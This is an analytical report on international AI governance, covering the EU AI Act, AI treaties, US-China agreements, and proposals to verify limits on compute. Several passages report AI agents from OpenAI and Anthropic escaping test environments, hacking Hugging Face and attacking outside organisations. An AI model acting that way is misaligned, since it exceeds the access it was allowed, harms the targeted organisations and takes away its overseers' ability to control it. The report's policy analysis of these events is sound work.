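American reluctance to accept binding treaties predates Trump, however. Under George W. Bush, the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Senate voted down the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 under Bill Clinton. Binding treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority can block them under a president of either party. The United States is now also leaving agreements that place few burdens on it.

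Few countries have followed the United States. Argentina also announced that it would leave the WHO, but Finke found no state other than the United States that had used the Paris Agreement's exit clause. Some withdrawals had different causes. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

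The evidence for a wider change is stronger for new obligations. The pandemic negotiators missed their deadline after the United States left the talks, and the Antalya climate conference failed without an American delegation. Gao reports that the shipping organisation's secretary-general blamed its difficulties on changes of government, new priorities and unexpected conflicts rather than on any single country. Other governments thus seem willing to keep most of the obligations they have already accepted, but they have become more reluctant to add to them or pay for them.

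Several events could show whether this reading is right. If a new American president returns to the WHO and the Paris Agreement in 2029, the withdrawals will look more like the policy of one government, especially if the Senate also supports rejoining the climate convention. If other large contributors leave before then, the change extends beyond the United States. The pandemic annex, due in May 2027, offers an earlier test. The United States is not negotiating it, so another failure would be hard to blame mainly on Washington.

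Seabed mining may provide evidence even sooner. If NOAA issues a permit, other countries with mining companies can refuse minerals mined under it or start issuing their own licences. Their response will be better evidence of how committed they are to the Authority than their unanimous statement in July.

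## What governments have accepted on AI so far

No treaty on AI was in force in early December 2026. The European Union's members have gone furthest, by letting a central body examine AI models and fine the companies that build them. Elsewhere, governments have mostly agreed to talk, study the technology or warn each other of accidents.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Duration and exit | What the central body can do |
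|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Member states, and companies that offer AI in the Union | No end date; a state must leave the Union | Evaluate models, restrict them and fine developers |
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody yet; later, those that ratify | No end date; about three months' notice | Review progress and make recommendations |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Nobody | No end date | Publish assessments and host talks |
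| World AI Cooperation Organization | No known duty to limit AI | – | Promote cooperation |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nobody; political promises only | None stated | There is no central body |
| White House accord | Nobody; voluntary promises by six companies | None stated | There is no international body |

### The European Union's powers over developers

The AI Act of 2024 is European Union law, so it applies in all 27 member states without ratification. It covers many uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that developers of these models must give regulators technical documents and publish summaries of their training material. The most advanced models face closer oversight because they could contribute to large cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or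 escape human control. Their developers must assess and reduce these risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

The European Commission enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and a company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice. Unlike the governments on the IAEA's Board, member states do not vote on each case.

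Members accepted these powers within a legal order that already had courts and fines, as they did with the emissions cap. They also gave up little, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and the Act exempts military and national security uses. France, Germany and Italy, which had young AI companies to protect, were more reluctant. In November 2023 they argued that developers of such models should regulate themselves, though they later agreed to a compromise. The AI Act is therefore good evidence that states will centralise authority over companies, but weaker evidence that they will do so over an industry in which they lead.

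### From questions to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked the largest developers what safeguards they had, how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market.

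By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed serious accidents. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 6 November the Commission asked the two companies how many such incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

Discussing these requests with journalists in Lisbon, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing. The Commission therefore depends heavily on what developers notice and choose to tell it. The ozone treaty had a similar weakness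 until scientists detected the CFC-11 emissions in the air, but no monitoring station can detect an AI agent that has left its test environment.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not yet fined either company or restricted its models.

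A formal case would raise the question of whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts some research and the models were being tested. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the law's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the European market, and that this happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research. No court has ruled on either argument.

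The political risk may be as great as the legal one. President Trump has accused the Union of using its technology laws to target American companies. American threats helped to delay the shipping charge, and a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke similar threats. The Union has more economic power than the developing countries threatened over shipping, but its members would have to stay united to resist them.

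Members have meanwhile added new duties to the Act. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament called in November for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, covering technologies with consequences for global security. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, but such resolutions do not bind the Commission or the member states.

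### The first AI treaty

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, opened for signature a framework convention on AI, which it calls the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The convention requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. Parties must assess the risks, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and give people seriously affected by an AI system a way to complain.

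The convention exempts much of what matters for frontier AI. It does not apply to national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore fully comply while training a dangerous model for its armed forces.

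The convention always covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's duties directly and taking "other measures" of its own. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show that states use this choice differently. Norway will apply the duties directly to private companies, while Ukraine promises only other appropriate measures. The European Union will implement the convention "exclusively" through its AI Act and other existing EU law, according to a draft of its decision to join published by EU Monitor. The Union thus joined without having to change its own rules, as the selection argument predicts.

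A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will review how well states carry out the convention and make recommendations. It will not be a court and cannot impose penalties. The convention has no end date, but any party can leave at about three months' notice and, unlike a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, does not have to give a reason.

Even these modest terms have attracted few ratifications. By late October 2026 twenty states and the European Union had signed, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the Union had ratified. The convention takes effect about three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, so it could not have been in force by December. None of the Union's 27 members has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three ratifications required from Council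 members must come from the fifteen other European signatories, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of human rights in AI without making detailed changes at home, though it is legally bound not to defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify. Ratifying would go further and help create the Conference, which could gradually develop shared expectations about what the broad wording requires.

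Many treaties take several years to enter into force, so the delay does not yet prove that states are reluctant. But the convention requires little of its parties and needs only five ratifications. If it has still not entered into force in 2028, slow parliaments will no longer be a convincing explanation.

### The United Nations and a Chinese-led organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both limited to non-military uses. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks, and their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

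Neither can bind anyone. On the scale of central powers described earlier, they belong with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, at the level of forum and advice. The United States still objected when the Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel has no inspectors or sanctions, so the objection concerned whether the UN should have a role in AI governance at all.

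China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it a year later with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes its purpose as promoting global AI governance. Some observers saw the organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose partners include Japan, Britain and Australia.

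Promoting governance does not require a member to limit its AI. In the month of the launch, a Chinese legal scholar was still arguing for a treaty-based organisation that could set binding standards and monitor compliance, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Even with those powers, the organisation could bind only the states that joined, and most of the leading developers are in the United States. If China, the only leading AI power among the members, let the organisation examine Chinese models, that would be stronger evidence that members are willing to accept central authority.

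### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have no AI treaty with each other. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two sides had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI, but little happened over the summer. The two leaders met again in Washington in September, and each government issued its own statement on the 26th. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the statements provided for a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November. The Chinese foreign ministry added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. The ministry's statement was one page long and gave few details.

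The leaders next met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Most of what officials reported from that meeting comes from interviews and speeches.

| Subject | In writing | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes, in the September statements | A direct line to report serious incidents | Part of wider talks on risks and benefits |
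| AI dialogue | Yes, in the September statements | To prevent misunderstandings and share ways of testing models | To prevent security risks |
| Humans in military decisions | No | Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved | Xi said AI must remain under human control |
| Common rules | No | Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" | Xi called for closer coordination |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the military understanding in a television interview the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted it among the trip's main achievements. But it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quoting the Chinese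 state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi asked both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted remarks do not mention military decisions.

Bessent's wording leaves room for disagreement. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would breach the first standard but perhaps not the second. It is also unclear how much involvement is enough, since an officer who approves each AI recommendation within seconds is involved but has little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

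In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The later understanding reported from Shenzhen covers far more, but the Chinese government has not confirmed it in the same terms. Neither promise includes a way to check compliance, and either government can drop them at any time because they have no expiry date or notice period.

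The incident channel requires less of both governments and may last longer. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which gave each side a way to explain an accident before the other reacted but did not limit weapons. Neither government has to reveal its models or slow its research, and each benefits if the other uses the line. But the channel's details were still unsettled when the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

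### The objections to going further

American officials give two main reasons for refusing stronger commitments. David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, argued in September that nobody could check whether China was keeping its word. He contrasted AI with the nuclear agreements of the Cold War and said, "we don’t have trust and we can’t verify", according to the Associated Press. He said that slowing down on those terms would "hand the whole ball game to China".

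The other reason is the lead itself. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after Shenzhen, using the abbreviation for superintelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI. In a speech at the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Yet he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). He would not accept rules that could "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The remarks are compatible if he means that each country should regulate its own companies after exchanging information with the other, but they rule out an international body with authority over either country.

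Sacks also said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. Public Chinese statements are less direct. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in an essay for slower development and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Both attacked a plan that would slow China more than the United States. Neither addressed an equal limit on both countries. Beijing might reject that too, because China is behind and would have to stop trying to catch up.

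Some of those who replied accept that strong commitments are out of reach for now. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but that the leaders did not need one, because acknowledging that AI endangers both countries would give their officials political room to work. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also spoke of a "growing need" for cooperation. Amodei defended a more ambitious aim, a joint limit on the speed of progress, though he expected it to be very difficult. He also argued that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, so the danger would remain if the United States refused to deal with Beijing.

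Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead, but said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". This partly answers his own government's worry about losing its lead, and it applies to promises that don't require either side to give up much. The difficulty of verification is also a weak objection to an incident channel, because each government can see for itself whether the other reports accidents that later come to light. It is a much stronger objection to a limit on training powerful models, where a state that secretly cheated could gain a lasting advantage. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that the fear of such cheating is reasonable.

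Verification is also a problem for Beijing. In September a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. Later that month Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is a voluntary promise by companies that no court can enforce, and it places no duty on the United States towards any other country, so a Chinese negotiator could fairly say that it does not meet the demand.

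## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Researchers have proposed far stronger commitments on AI than any government has accepted. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that most proposals since 2023 would regulate models by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but a government can measure it before training, whereas it often learns what a model can do only afterwards. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

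| Proposal | What states would promise | Central authority |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Aims and procedures first, costly duties in later protocols | Depends on the protocols |
| Conditional treaty | Audits of large models, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A network of national AI safety institutes |
| Inspection agency and chip agreement | Rules for frontier training at home; no advanced chips for states without such rules | An agency that monitors national rules |
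| Finke's design | A cap on training compute for five years | An organisation that proposes when to relax the cap |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | No large training runs and no research towards superintelligence, without an end date | An agency with inspectors and power to change limits |

Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose a framework convention that would let only an international laboratory develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Scholefield and colleagues propose instead a treaty under which safety institutes audit models during development, ideally including military ones. The audits are the treaty's weak point because, as Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged, current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Any decision to pause development would therefore depend on the auditors' judgement, which governments could dispute as they dispute the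 IAEA's findings.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) borrows most directly from the nuclear regime. An international agency would monitor national rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without certified rules from importing advanced chips. A registry would track each chip by a unique number, and auditors would check samples. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

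The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks) until developers can build it safely. It has published two versions of a treaty for this purpose. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the United States and China more control than that draft does.

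### Two designs, clause by clause

| Clause | The institute's draft (book version) | Finke's design |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, plus two if the parties agree |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice after extraordinary events; the state must first give up its large chip clusters | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |
| Inspection | Constant monitoring of large chip clusters; short-notice inspections elsewhere | Not specified |
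| Rule changes | The agency's head can change limits at once for 30 days; a majority of its council can keep the change | The new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap; the parties must agree |
| Punishment | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, force | Mainly damage to reputation |

The nearest precedent for the institute's unlimited term is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members agreed to make permanent only after a 25-year trial. Finke's proposal for a short term with one extension resembles New START, which expired without a replacement. His design could end the same way, because a state that wanted to race ahead could let it lapse by refusing both the proposed conditions and the extension. He also warns that developers who expected the cap to lapse would spend its last months preparing to expand.

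Both exit clauses copy the wording that the United States used to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and North Korea used to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea kept what it had built when it left. To prevent this, the institute's draft would require a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. None of the nine regimes compared earlier contains such a duty, and it would be hardest to enforce against the countries with the most chips.

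Finke chose four months because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. An outsider with enough chips could therefore catch up quickly, and members would want to be free to respond. If no outsider could do this, he would leave out the exit clause.

The institute modelled its short-notice inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members requested none in its first 25 years. In the book version, a majority of a 15-member council can order an inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues instead require consensus in a council initially made up of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would receive all the agency's data and run their own checks. This arrangement is closer to New START, whose inspections continued until the pandemic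 and then the war in Ukraine stopped them. It also seems easier for two rivals to accept.

The nearest precedent for changing the limits is the ozone treaty's adjustment rule. It has worked well, but every adjustment so far has been made by consensus, and each takes about a year. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an emergency alone, but the resulting recommendations are not binding. The institute's draft would let one official make binding decisions quickly. Finke took the Vienna Convention as his model because its members also left the difficult terms for later, but his cap would apply from the first day. The Pandemic Agreement is a less encouraging precedent for deferral, because states cannot sign it until they agree on its annex.

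The institute's proposal goes further on punishment than Bernard Baruch's did in 1946. A member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent. Those attacks destroyed equipment but also led Iran to block most inspections. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

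### What the leading states would give up

The institute would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had already exceeded this limit. People could keep using existing AI, and the agency could exempt safe uses such as medical technology, but frontier training would stop. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Chemical companies expected to profit from replacements for CFCs, but a company that sells ever more capable AI has no obvious substitute to offer.

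Whether the gain justifies the sacrifice depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. A government that believed this could justify very large sacrifices, but one that considered the danger remote would see mostly losses, and its successor might judge the danger differently.

Neither the United States nor China seems ready to bind itself to such a limit. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither was worried enough to halt development, and American officials have since rejected both a slowdown and international regulation. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely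 until the major powers see a benefit in mutual restraint.

States would give up less under a much higher threshold, or under a pause that applied only after a failed audit. But an audit that stopped one country's best model while its rival's model passed would quickly test that country's commitment.

### Can anyone verify a limit on training?

Those who think compliance could be verified point mainly to the size and cost of frontier training. It needs thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and few companies can make the chips or the equipment used to produce them. Belfield notes that many steps in this supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to registered buildings.

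Inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were doing without learning a company's or an army's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that both sides can later check the owner's account of its work. The design does not address hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how governments could track AI chips, but leaves out ordinary consumer chips and legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. This work makes it more plausible that inspectors could monitor a cooperative state's declared chips. That is not enough, because a state could hide other chips, as Iraq hid a nuclear programme before 1991.

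Monitoring AI training gets harder every year because better methods reduce the compute needed, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft requires monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the trend continued for three years, reaching the same capability would take 1/27 of the compute, and a single H100 could do what had taken 16.

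The institute therefore proposes restricting research as well. Its agency would interview AI researchers, place auditors in some organisations, and monitor where people with dangerous expertise live and work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. The American consultants of 1946 considered and rejected a similar approach, partly because inspectors would have had to keep track of scientists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that AI may soon automate much of this research, in which case monitoring people would reveal less.

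Even good inspection may become too expensive as a pause continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. At first, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After two years, its added computing power would cut that to 5.74 months, leaving the leader less time to discover the breach and respond.

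In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if it does. Cheating therefore has no expected benefit once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring must become more intensive to reach that level. A country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, the difference between its payoffs from cooperating and racing. With Gan's assumed costs, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

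These numbers are illustrative, and the costs exclude the risk of exposing secrets to inspectors. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, about two in three breaches would go undetected, which few defence ministries would tolerate. The general trend is more useful than the dates. A pause becomes harder to police if chips keep accumulating, so a limit on installing new chips could matter as much as the limit on training.

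### Chips as a penalty and a payment

Both Belfield and the institute would deny advanced chips to countries that don't join. This works like the ozone treaty's trade bans, and it is more practical than a similar penalty for climate because the chip supply chain is concentrated. It could be very effective against countries that depend on imported chips, but much less so against one that can make its own. Unlike the ban on trade in CFCs, it would also cost members' companies valuable sales.

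The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to deny them would add little pressure to join a treaty. Relaxing those restrictions could instead be part of China's reward for joining. But more chips would also help China catch up faster if the agreement failed.

Scholefield and colleagues suggest sharing AI technology and resources with other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar promise about peaceful nuclear energy. Such promises probably work better when they are specific. India and China stayed out of the ozone treaty until its vague promises of aid became a fund with a budget. The institute's draft relies on voluntary contributions to help members' AI programmes, which is closer to the ozone treaty's early promises than to its later fund.

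### How fast the rules would have to change

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, and the Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, about 45 months later. One common measure of AI progress is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a system can complete with a given reliability. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double about eleven times in 45 months and grow roughly 2,000-fold, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year.

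The trend may not last that long, and task length does not measure danger directly. But even if task length doubled every eight months, it would grow nearly 50-fold.

| Procedure | Time | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|
| From the SARS outbreak to new health regulations in force | 55 months | About 14 |
| From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol in force | 45 months | About 11 |
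| New shipping rule under tacit acceptance | At least 22 months | 5 or 6 |
| Tighter ozone limit by adjustment | About 12 months | 3 |
| Emergency change under the institute's draft | Immediate | None |

If a framework convention left all its limits to a later protocol, those limits would therefore probably come too late. The ozone negotiators had time to wait because the damage built up over decades. An AI agreement would need at least a provisional limit from the start, as Finke proposes, even if negotiators had to guess the right level.

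It would also need a way to change that limit without a new round of ratification. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have governments revise the compute threshold at a yearly meeting. Heim and Koessler suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. At the estimated rate of improvement, a threshold left unchanged would be about three times too high after a year, but only about 1.2 times too high after two months.

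States could avoid some of these decisions by writing a schedule into the treaty, as they did with the European emissions cap and the original Montreal Protocol. For example, a compute threshold could fall by two-thirds each year unless the parties voted to stop it. Governments would then know the expected burden when they signed, and a central body would need its emergency powers only for surprises, such as the invention of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress in a single step.

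### The case against the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and uncertain.

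She replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not justify copying the IAEA. Belfield responds more directly to the objection that the technologies differ. He argues that frontier training depends on scarce, expensive and visible equipment, much as bomb-making does. He acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if large data centres became unnecessary because algorithms improved or training could be spread across many sites.

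The comparison with nuclear treaties is strongest for declared data centres and chip factories, and weakest for software and ideas. The nuclear record also gives reason for caution, because the IAEA had existed for forty years before its Board approved the Additional Protocol, and many states still have not accepted it.

### Are the 2026 incidents a shock?

A year before OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, Scholefield and colleagues suggested that people may respond to AI risks only after seeing concrete harm. They urged governments to set up incident reporting to reveal evidence of such harm. The incident channel between the United States and China could be such a response.

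The break-ins may have sped up that agreement, but the two governments were planning a dialogue before the companies disclosed them. The break-ins also did much less visible harm than the shocks that preceded earlier treaties. SARS killed hundreds of people, while the AI agents damaged only computer systems, as far as the companies have disclosed.

Governments have also not drawn a common lesson, whereas most did from SARS. The EU used its legal powers, while the US government relied on voluntary promises by companies. Five months is too short to rule out a larger effect, since governments took two and a half years after SARS began to revise the health regulations. The atomic bomb was a far greater shock and led governments to discuss radical plans for several years, but they adopted none of them.

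### Designs with and without precedent

The precedents favour starting with a reciprocal limit between the United States and China that each country can check for itself. Inspectors could protect secrets through managed access, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The limit could apply for a trial period and tighten on a schedule, and other changes would require both countries' consent. At the end of the trial, the parties could choose between a limited and an indefinite extension, as they did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that one state's refusal would not end the agreement. Other countries would join for guaranteed access to chips, which outsiders would lose.

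Several of the stronger proposals for frontier AI have no successful precedent. No treaty discussed here allows one official to tighten binding limits on a great power's main industry overnight, requires a departing state to surrender its equipment, or requires members to tolerate an attack on their own territory. An international laboratory with sole control of the most dangerous work would resemble the atomic authority that was proposed in 1946 but never created.

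That record should lower expectations, but it doesn't prove that such powers are impossible. Finke points out that the IAEA's control over national nuclear programmes was itself unprecedented, and says states consented to it because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war.
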